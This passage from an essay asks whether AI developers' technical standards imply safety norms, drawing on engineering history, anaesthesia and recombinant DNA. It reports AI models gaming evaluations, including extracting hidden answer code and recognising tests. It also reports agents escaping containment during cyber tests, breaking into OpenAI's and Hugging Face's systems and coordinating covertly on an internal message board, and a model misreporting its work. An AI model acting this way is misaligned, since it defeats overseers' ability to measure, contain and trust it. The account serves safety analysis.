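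The example is hypothetical, and it relies on the researchers' market value. The post argues that companies would hesitate to fire people who are worth tens of millions of dollars each and nearly irreplaceable. That may be true of a few dozen stars. But Bansal counts close to 400,000 tech layoffs between the start of 2025 and June 2026, and Meta laid off around a tenth of its workforce in May. Most developers are more like Griffin's interviewee who feared the blacklist, and a standard that only the most sought-after developers can safely keep is not yet a professional standard.

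Even star researchers may not keep their bargaining power for long. Lovely points out that researchers at the leading companies are working to make themselves obsolete, and that if they succeed, they would lose their leverage first. The profession Sharma describes would take years to build, and in that time the people best placed to insist on it may lose the power to do so.

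## Which safety norms follow from good technical work?

It is fairly plausible that AI researchers and the engineers who design AI systems have a practice, whatever is true of the wider workforce. Premise 2 adds that the standards of their work, taken seriously, call for safe conduct. To test this premise fairly, we can start with standards that developers accept for reasons unrelated to safety and see which safety norms follow from each. If the reasoning also relies on concern for other people, part of the resulting norm comes from that concern and not from the standards.

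### Honest measurement

The rule against judging a model by its score on its training data is one case of a broader standard of accuracy, that developers should claim no more than their tests support. This standard becomes very demanding when they are testing for rare and serious failures.

Suppose a team checks a medical chatbot for dangerous advice and finds no failures in 300 independent tests. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which is just under 5% when p is 1%. The team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but it has no basis for claiming a much lower one. Under what statisticians call the "rule of three", the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

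With a limit of 1%, a chatbot used a million times could still give dangerous advice on up to 10,000 occasions. To claim a rate below one in a million, the team would need about three million tests without a failure. That is expensive but possible for a chatbot that answers in seconds. It is much harder for an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Three million one-hour tasks would take more than 340 years of running time, or about four months with a thousand copies running at once, and somebody would still have to check the results.

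The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but 300 rewordings of one question are not 300 independent tests. It further assumes that test conditions match real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for long-running tasks, they saw failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and then restored limited access. Public use differs even more from test conditions, because some members of the public will try to make a model fail.

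A developer who takes the standards of good technical work seriously already has some safety norms. Anyone who reports a clean result should also report how many tests the team ran, under what conditions, and how high the failure rate could still be. Telling a customer that a failure "does not happen" after 300 clean tests is bad work. But a team that reports "300 clean tests, so the rate could be as high as 1%" has fully met the standard, which doesn't require it to run more tests or to keep its chatbot away from patients.

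### Measurements that broke down

Evaluators sometimes keep to this standard even when a simpler claim would be more convenient. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR usually reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This time, METR found that the estimate depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

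METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several informative long tasks then had no data. METR said it did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

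It could have published only the 11.3-hour figure and truthfully said that it had followed its usual method. The other figures show how much the result depends on that method. A customer who wants reliable software should count a cheated pass as a failure, but someone worried about what the model could do against its instructions has reason to count the same exploit as a sign of ability. Statistical analysis can't settle which way to count, because the two people want to know different things.

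METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers need this information, like the confidence intervals, to judge how much to trust the results.

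METR found the model's fairly open cheating reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggests that the company would also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR had already observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, even three million clean tests are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

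OpenAI had a different problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software tasks that it published in 2024 and that the industry widely used to measure coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the task never mentioned. All the leading models in the study could also reproduce parts of the original tasks or solutions from memory, so they had seen at least some of the answers in training.

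Bad tests lower scores, and leaked answers raise them. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so little room remained for improvement that reflected skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the newer test's problems were also broken, and it retracted the recommendation.

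A company gives up little when it abandons a test on which scores have nearly stopped rising. Retracting its own recent advice is more embarrassing, but a good scientist should do it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also rates the older test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, so OpenAI is not the only source for that judgement.

These corrections matter for safety because OpenAI uses such results when it decides whether to deploy a model. If it underestimates a model's ability, it could omit safeguards that the model needs. But OpenAI's staff did not have to care about this risk to see that a test is bad if it rejects correct answers.

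### From measuring to releasing

Honest measurement governs what developers say, but safety depends at least as much on what they do. One engineering norm that might connect the two is that developers should not release a system they cannot characterise or stop.

Some safety norms could follow from what a developer claims by releasing a system. Releasing it for some purpose presents it as fit for that purpose, and that claim needs support, including a description of how the system behaves in that use and how often and how badly it fails. Nobody can test every circumstance, so some of the system's behaviour always stays unknown, and engineers deal with this by building in ways to notice trouble and halt the system. A developer who has neither an adequate description nor a way to halt the system has no good reason to call it fit for use.

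A developer could avoid this problem by withdrawing the claim and releasing the system with a notice that nobody knows how it will behave. The notice would be honest, and software companies have long released early versions on roughly these terms. A duty to measure honestly therefore isn't enough to explain why such a release would be wrong. It would be wrong because the system may hurt people, including many who never saw the notice.

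A defender of premise 2 can answer that engineers not only measure things but also make things that are supposed to work, so an engineer who ships something out of control has not finished the job. This is a reasonable account of good engineering, but it requires treating harm to outsiders as a defect in the product, even though a polluting factory, for example, can work exactly as its designers intended.

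OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows how easily developers can treat a safety problem as a defect. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it would push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

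Altman defended a safety decision as an ordinary judgement about quality, as premise 2 would suggest. But this was an easy case, because the people most likely to suffer were OpenAI's customers, and a company has commercial reasons not to sell its customers an assistant that misleads them. A product that served its users well but harmed other people would be a harder case.

### The Hugging Face incident

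In July 2026, a test, not a release, harmed strangers. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the company was running internal tests of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models, chiefly an internal research model but also GPT-5.6 Sol, got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, and the report describes it as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. The incident also bears on Burbidge's premise that AI is a limited tool.

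A norm about release does not cover the case, so it has to be widened to prohibit running models that developers cannot contain, even in tests. Premise 2 faces a problem here because a standard of good testing had helped make the tests dangerous. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. This was a sound reason, because a test with every safeguard in place measures the safeguards as well as the model and may understate what the model can do.

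Accuracy and containment can conflict, and a good tester needs to know which comes first. Some virology experiments need a live virus, and virologists do them in sealed laboratories because no result is worth an outbreak. AI developers can also put containment first. But the reason to do so is to protect people outside the laboratory, so the norm depends on concern for them as well as on standards of good technical work.

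The standards of good experimental work should have been enough to prompt a faster response at OpenAI. Exame's *'Deveríamos ter agido antes', diz OpenAI sobre invasão* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access by an agent in late May, more than a month and a half before the incident became public. In early July, agents' activity caused an outage. Staff repaired the damage and resumed the tests before they understood what the behaviour meant. OpenAI has accepted that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. An experimenter who sees something that the set-up should have made impossible ought to stop and find out why, because the experiment is no longer the one the team designed.

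The agents' communication would also have undermined the statistics, because runs are not independent tests once one agent can pass a trick to others. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents turned an internal software system into a message board, where they shared technical information and coordinated without human direction. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

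Burbidge, in his essay for The New Atlantis, calls machine learning "a mechanism for releasing human intentions into the world". He expects human intentions to keep directing what AI is, and he ridicules the idea of AI as a "capable self-mover". Part of his view still holds after the incident. People chose the tests, disabled the safeguards and built the enclosure that failed, so people were responsible, as he would insist. The incident also doesn't prove that the agents had purposes of their own in any deep sense, since a chemical reaction can run out of control too.

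Burbidge wrongly infers that a task limits a system because a human set it. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal set by people, but they used methods nobody had given them, and their actions affected a company that had never agreed to take part. Burbidge conceded that Snell would be right if AI were an all-purpose tool. One incident does not show that it is, but it does show that developers' mistakes can affect people well beyond those they know and work with.

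### Safety cases

OpenAI first responded by halting reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks in August on the latest models it intended to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. Expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Staff were to pause that activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

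The new controls did not prevent another escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The ability to stop a model can therefore be measured, at least while the model is still inside the company's systems. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in those systems in October.

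On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more systematic approach, which would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, supported by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

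Much of the proposal turns the standards of good research into a procedure. Scientists already expect colleagues to challenge their claims, and they expect one another to withdraw claims that lose their support. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, describes a version in which a colleague from outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. If a new finding undermines the argument, the company must be ready to pause the runs that depend on it. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings.

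The senior reviewers would include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto a run. This gives a sceptical expert real power, but all of the reviewers work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from one stage of development or deployment to the next, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

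A safety case shifts the burden of proof in a way that good research practice does not obviously require. The team must show that a run is safe enough to continue, rather than continuing until somebody shows that it is dangerous. Researchers who claim that a run is safe have to support the claim, but they could start the run without making any claim. Requiring them to make one reflects a judgment about harm, that an avoidable accident is worse than a needless delay, which is sensible when the accident could be severe.

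The definition of a safety case includes a similar judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Evidence can show how safe a system is, but someone has to decide what level of safety is acceptable before the argument can reach its conclusion.

### What the ACM and IEEE codes add

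The two associations' codes cover both technical standards and concern for other people. Under the IEEE's 2020 code, members agree to be honest and realistic in claims based on available data, to seek and offer honest criticism of technical work, and to acknowledge and correct errors. METR's caveats and OpenAI's retraction are good examples of this conduct. Members also agree to take on technical tasks only if they are qualified or have disclosed their limitations.

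Under the ACM's 2018 code, computing professionals should thoroughly evaluate computer systems and their impacts, including possible risks. Its passage on machine learning comes close to the norm about release: if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. Most of this follows from the standards of good measurement and engineering, and a developer with no interest in ethics could accept nearly all of it as advice on how to do the job.

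Other clauses specify what purposes technical work should serve. IEEE members promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The ACM's code makes the public good the central concern of all professional computing work, and calls on members to contribute to human well-being, avoid harm and respect privacy. Someone can build a fast, secure and well-tested system without having any of these aims. The word "paramount" also ranks the public's welfare above an employer's wishes and technical achievement, and no test result could establish that ranking.

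Some clauses follow only partly from good technical work. The IEEE's duty to disclose promptly any factors that might endanger the public depends partly on honesty, since an engineer who hides a known fault from users misleads them about the product. But the engineer may have made no claims to strangers, so the duty to warn them also depends on concern for their safety. Rules against discrimination also have a technical part, since a medical tool that works badly for a small group of patients has a fault that a good tester will look for. Yet the tool with the best average accuracy may neglect that group, and accepting a slightly worse average for the sake of fairness is not a technical decision.

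Because practitioners wrote these codes, a defender of premise 2 might say that the public's welfare is already part of the practice. Computing professionals may accept this norm, but their acceptance doesn't show that it follows from good technical work. Members could vote to remove the public-welfare clause and still have a complete account of how to test software, whereas removing the clause on honest claims would leave that account incomplete.

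### Known risk and acceptable risk

AI companies' safety policies also leave someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes such policies as protocols for keeping risk at "an acceptable level". The company can use tests to measure how much risk remains after the safeguards, but test results don't determine whether that risk is small enough.

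Suppose the medical chatbot's developers have run their three million clean tests and can honestly claim a failure rate below one in a million. If people use it a million times a day, it could still fail about once a day. That is no cause for worry if the failure is a misspelt drug name that every pharmacist will recognise, but if it is a lethal dose, it could mean 365 deaths a year. A health service might accept that if the chatbot prevented many more deaths than it caused. A patient who expects to benefit might accept it too, but someone who dies because a neighbour followed the chatbot's advice never had the choice. Testers can work out the number of deaths without knowing who ought to bear the risk.

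Even the choice of 95% confidence depends on the stakes. For 99% confidence, the team would need about 4.6 million clean tests to support the same claim. A higher level lowers the chance of wrongly declaring the system safe, but makes testing slower and more expensive. A level of 95% is more than enough for a spelling mistake but may be too low for a lethal dose. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. It supports premise 2 a little, because good testers already think about consequences when they decide how much evidence is enough. It weakens premise 4 more, because testers need some view of how bad those consequences are.

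Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematical methods alone cannot remove the vagueness in what counts as a safe system. They borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which two options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. More data about the options will not settle such a choice. Dobbe and his colleagues want developers to consult the people a system will affect rather than choose for them, and to treat dissent as a sign that the design may need to change.

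Collecting complaints from users and bystanders could become a standard of good development, because complaints reveal faults that tests miss. But a company that collects complaints only as data can overrule every one of them. Dobbe and his colleagues want the people affected to help decide what the system should do, and the argument for giving them that power is political rather than technical.

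OpenAI's leaders take a similar view of the largest choices. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They say society must set those limits but leave open how anyone would enforce them. They propose measuring progress with perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside other evaluations. The perplexity values OpenAI publishes come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal therefore leaves acceptable risk for the public to decide, but its measurements do not yet meet the field's own standard that others should be able to check a result.

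Independent checking would solve only the second problem. A team could build a system that identifies political dissidents in a crowd, report its error rate honestly, let outsiders replicate the tests, keep the system contained during development and give it a reliable off switch. The team would have met every standard of measurement and control described here, and improving the system's accuracy would help the police catch more dissidents. A good developer might well refuse to build it, but the reason would have to be the harm to the dissidents.

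## Have other technical fields made themselves safer from within?

An AI developer can test systems well and still be willing to build one that picks dissidents out of a crowd. Refusing takes concern for people outside the profession. American engineers' standards had a similar gap a century ago. Their early codes of ethics put the employer first, and the profession took about sixty years to put the public first. If engineers could make that change, AI developers might too. Anaesthetists and molecular biologists also tried to make their own work safer, and all three fields left a record of the results.

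### How engineers came to put the public first

In 1912, the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, one of two societies that later merged to form the IEEE, adopted a code that required members to treat protecting a client's or employer's interests as their "first professional obligation" and to avoid any act contrary to it. In *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), the historian Edwin Layton links this loyalty to the societies' leaders, many of whom were managers or owners in the industries that employed the members.

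In 1947 the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a joint body of the main American engineering societies, asked engineers to have "due regard" for the life and health of people affected by their work. In the mid-1970s it strengthened the wording to require engineers to "hold paramount" the public's safety, health and welfare. Under the earlier wording, an engineer could give safety due regard and still let a deadline outweigh it. Other societies adopted the new wording, though the IEEE did not use "paramount" until the late 2010s.

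Engineers wrote these clauses themselves, but not in isolation. In 1937 a gas explosion at a school in New London, Texas, killed nearly 300 people, most of them children, and Texas began to license engineers the same year. In 1972 San Francisco's new rail system, BART, dismissed three engineers who had raised concerns about its automatic train control with the board of directors. Months later a train failed to stop at the end of the line and ran off the track. When the engineers sued, the IEEE filed a brief in their support. The case was settled out of court, so no judge ruled on whether an engineer's duty to the public limits what an employer may demand.

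It is very hard to say how many accidents the "paramount" clause has prevented, because the societies adopted it at different times, during a decade in which the United States also created new federal agencies for workplace and product safety. The record is clearer for boiler codes, a narrower technical standard. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state wrote its own boiler rules, and the mechanical engineers' society published a national code about ten years later. States gradually wrote that code into law, and boiler explosions became rare. The engineers knew how thick the steel had to be, but manufacturers who disagreed had to comply only because legislators had made the code law.

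### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that in the cold, the rubber O-rings in the joints between each booster's sections would seal too slowly to hold back hot gas. They recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F, the lowest at any earlier launch. NASA's managers objected. Thiokol's managers then met privately, and one of them told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company reversed its advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. The philosopher Michael Davis later based an argument about professional duty on the remark about hats.

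In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers had largely followed the rules. She had begun her research looking for broken rules and expecting something like a simple story of managers overruling engineers.

The standard for an acceptable result had changed over the years. The joint's designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. Engineers studied the damage, calculated how much erosion a ring could survive and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, they did the same and accepted more. By 1985 most flights returned with some damage. Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". At each step, people compared the latest damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design. The Thiokol engineers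 who objected in January 1986 had taken part in many of those earlier decisions.

Vaughan's account suggests that good technical standards do not always lead to safety. NASA expected engineering arguments to rest on numbers, which is a sound rule, but Thiokol's engineers could not put a number on the danger of cold, so their worry counted as a weak argument. It would have counted for more if NASA had required proof that the launch was safe. A safety case places that burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

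Better technical work would have helped the engineers who argued against launching Challenger. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, participants in the meeting the night before the launch compared only the flights on which the O-rings had suffered damage. One of these had taken place in warm weather, so temperature seemed to matter little. Including the undamaged flights reveals a pattern. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had O-ring damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. In a 1989 reanalysis of data that everyone at the meeting had access to, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated that a launch at 31°F carried at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure, against about 2% at 60°F.

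So engineers who met the standards of their own field would have had a strong case against launching, but they would still have needed somebody to act on it. NASA redesigned the joint and reorganised its safety offices, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven people. Insulating foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a routine maintenance issue. The board that investigated the accident drew on Vaughan's work and found the same kind of drift.

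AI developers revise what they accept in a similar way, as OpenAI's staff did when they resumed testing after the outage of July 2026. One such decision isn't a drift in standards, but a team that has carried on after one anomaly will find it easier to do so after the next. The usual protection is a limit that the team sets in advance and cannot revise alone.

### Monitoring patients under anaesthesia

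Anaesthetists began with evidence about their own mistakes. In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, a biomedical engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues published an analysis of 359 preventable incidents that anaesthesia staff had described in interviews. Human error was the main factor in 82% of them, and equipment failure in only 14%. An example of human error would be failing to notice in time that a tube in the breathing circuit had come loose.

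Outside pressure was also growing. In 1982 the television network ABC broadcast a documentary warning that anaesthetic accidents would kill or cause brain damage in 6,000 people. Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals shared a malpractice insurer, and anaesthetists accounted for a much larger share of its payments than of the doctors it covered. A committee of Harvard anaesthetists reviewed the claims and concluded that closer monitoring of patients would have prevented many of the injuries.

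In 1985 the hospitals adopted the committee's minimum standards. An anaesthetist had to stay in the operating room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, monitor breathing and circulation continuously, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing circuit disconnected. Careful anaesthetists already did most of this, so the committee was asking everyone to meet a standard the field already recognised as good work. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted a national version in October 1986.

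In 1989 John Eichhorn, who led the Harvard committee, published a count of major accidents during surgery that were due solely to anaesthesia, among relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. Before the standards there were 10 accidents, five of them fatal, in about 757,000 anaesthetics, or one in 75,700. In the three years afterwards there was one accident, which was not fatal, in 244,000.

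The rate fell by more than two-thirds, but 11 accidents are very few to judge by. The later period contained 24% of the anaesthetics, so if the standards had made no difference, each accident would have had about a 24% chance of falling in that period. A result at least this good, with at most one of the 11 accidents in the later period, would then occur by chance about 21% of the time.

The timing raises further doubts, because drugs, training and anaesthetic machines were all improving and hospitals were buying pulse oximeters, finger clips that measure blood oxygen. The Harvard standards encouraged this device but did not at first require it. Its benefit was also hard to prove. In a Danish-led trial published in 1993, Jakob Møller and his colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to monitoring with or without an oximeter. Staff using it detected far more episodes of low oxygen,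 but the two groups had similar rates of complications and death after surgery.

Even the size of the long-term improvement is disputed. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999) presented anaesthesia as a model for the rest of medicine, with deaths down from about two in 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 or 300,000. Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist, reviewed the evidence in 2002 and put the death rate at that time at about one in 13,000. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about which patients to include and which deaths to attribute to the anaesthetic. Anaesthesia very probably did become safer, and the standards probably helped, but nobody has isolated their effect.

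Still, this is the most encouraging of the three cases for premise 2. Anaesthetists studied their own errors, and their remedy came from their own idea of careful work. But they had advantages that most AI developers lack. An anaesthetist whose patient stops breathing sees the consequence within minutes, and anyone in the operating room can see whether the anaesthetist has left. The insurer also had a financial reason to check. Whether a developer has held the public's welfare paramount is much harder to observe.

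### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Molecular biologists acted on the risks of their work before any accident happened. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to take genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and insert them into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks.

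In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter on the academy's behalf asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied.

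The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Microbiologists already used sealed cabinets and special laboratories for dangerous germs. The participants added a requirement that riskier experiments use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that some experiments should not be done yet.

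The scientists were partly applying their field's own rules for handling pathogens, but they extended those rules because they feared harming the public. Some also feared being sued. Lawyers at the meeting explained how courts might treat a laboratory whose bacteria made somebody ill, and according to several accounts of the conference, this session was when reluctant scientists began to accept strict rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, so a laboratory that ignored them risked losing its grants.

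No illness or outbreak is known to have come from this kind of research, but that does not show that the precautions worked, because later evidence suggested that most of the experiments were much less dangerous than the scientists had feared. The institutes began to relax their guidelines before the end of the decade, and Watson came to regard the moratorium he had signed as a mistake. A defender of the moratorium can reply that nobody knew this in 1974, and that finding out was worth a few months' delay.

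Critics have also objected to who made the decisions at Asilomar and what they discussed. The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory hazards and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, because they needed agreement within four days and these questions would have divided the room. But this choice also made the matter one for experts. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, making public policy in private. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that Asilomar was a poor model for governing gene editing, because scientists had defined the risks before anyone else could say what was at stake.

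Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, support the critics. In 1976 the city council halted some of the planned work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, most without scientific training, to study it. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under somewhat stricter conditions than the federal ones. Laypeople could evidently follow the technical arguments and decide sensibly, so the difficulty of the science was not a good reason to exclude them.

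AI companies would find it harder to copy the moratorium than the meeting. In 1974 a fairly small number of laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and the results were not yet worth much money. But in 1976 Herbert Boyer, whose experiments had helped prompt the worry, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech, and the federal guidelines did not bind private companies.

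### Testing the ACM's code

In all three fields, people changed the standards of a whole occupation. The effect of a written code on one practitioner's behavior is easier to test by experiment. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports such a test with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

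The researchers wrote 11 short dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted to an online forum. Each participant imagined being a lead developer at a fictional company and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM's code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

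This is evidence against a large effect, but not a small one. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the study could reliably detect a difference of roughly 27 percentage points on a single dilemma, and correcting for 11 comparisons raises that threshold. It would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the mind of one developer in ten. The comparison group had also read a sentence about ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder. Participants reported what they would do, and the study did not observe their behavior. In the pilot, the software engineering researchers the team interviewed had not talked openly about their own ethical decisions.

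One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. The excess pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. McNamara and colleagues recount that Volkswagen engineers objected to their managers but did not alert the authorities. In the experiment, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics were willing to build the test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Yet 100 of the 105 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

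Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have built the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. The researchers suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from a list of principles. That is plausible, and it fits the way newcomers learn a craft from examples of good and bad work. But the students were not randomly assigned to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may also care more about ethics.

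The experiment is relevant to AI development, but its participants were general software developers and it predates the current industry. The evidence on AI developers comes mostly from interviews. None of the 40 Griffin interviewed in 2022 mentioned a code of ethics as a place to turn for help, which suggests that codes gave them little guidance.

### The Dutch bankers' oath

After the financial crisis, Dutch banks adopted an ethics statement, known as the bankers' oath, that requires more of people than a code they can ignore. *Oath and discipline*, from the Dutch banking association (NVB), explains that policymakers and supervisors at financial institutions have had to sign it since early 2013, and that employees are personally accountable for following the attached code of conduct. Since January 2015, the law has required everyone who works in the Dutch financial sector to take the oath.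 They promise, among other things, to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and to make the customer's interests central.

Tom Loonen and Mark Rutgers, two Dutch academics, questioned 800 bankers and found that employees opposed the bankers' oath and knew little about it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). They doubted that it would promote integrity or restore confidence in the banks.

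For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent 51 trained auditors to 201 bank branches across the Netherlands. Each played a customer who had €12,000 in savings, wanted to buy a car for €8,000 and asked about a loan. The Dutch institute for household budgets recommends that someone in this position keep about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could afford the car without borrowing. A loan would earn money for the bank and cost the customer interest.

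At 67 branches, the auditors did not mention ethics, and 31 of the advisers (46.3%) recommended the loan more strongly than using the savings. At another 67 branches, the auditor first said that bank employees had all taken an oath and asked what it was for. There, 20 advisers (29.9%) favored the loan. In the last group, the auditor complained that his or her own bank cared more about profit than about its clients, and asked how the adviser's bank protected its clients. In that group, 24 advisers (35.8%) favored the loan, which was not significantly lower than with no reminder.

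The researchers conclude that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to customers' interests, but their data support this only weakly, since the results for the two kinds of reminder differ by only four advisers. The effect of mentioning the oath is itself barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), and it disappears on their other measure, the average strength of the advice to borrow. The main change was in the share of neutral advisers, which rose from 4.5% without a reminder to 17.9% after a question about the oath.

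Weitzel and Kirchler tested only a reminder of the oath. Every adviser had already sworn to put customers at the centre, including those in the group where nearly half pushed the loan. With no unsworn bankers for comparison, the study cannot show whether the oath itself had improved their advice. The reminder also came from a customer who might complain. Of 130 finance professionals asked why it might work, 30% thought that it signalled a possible complaint and 25% chose a sense of moral obligation. Punishment is rare. The body that enforces the oath ruled on 59 cases in four years, in a sector where about 87,000 people had taken it.

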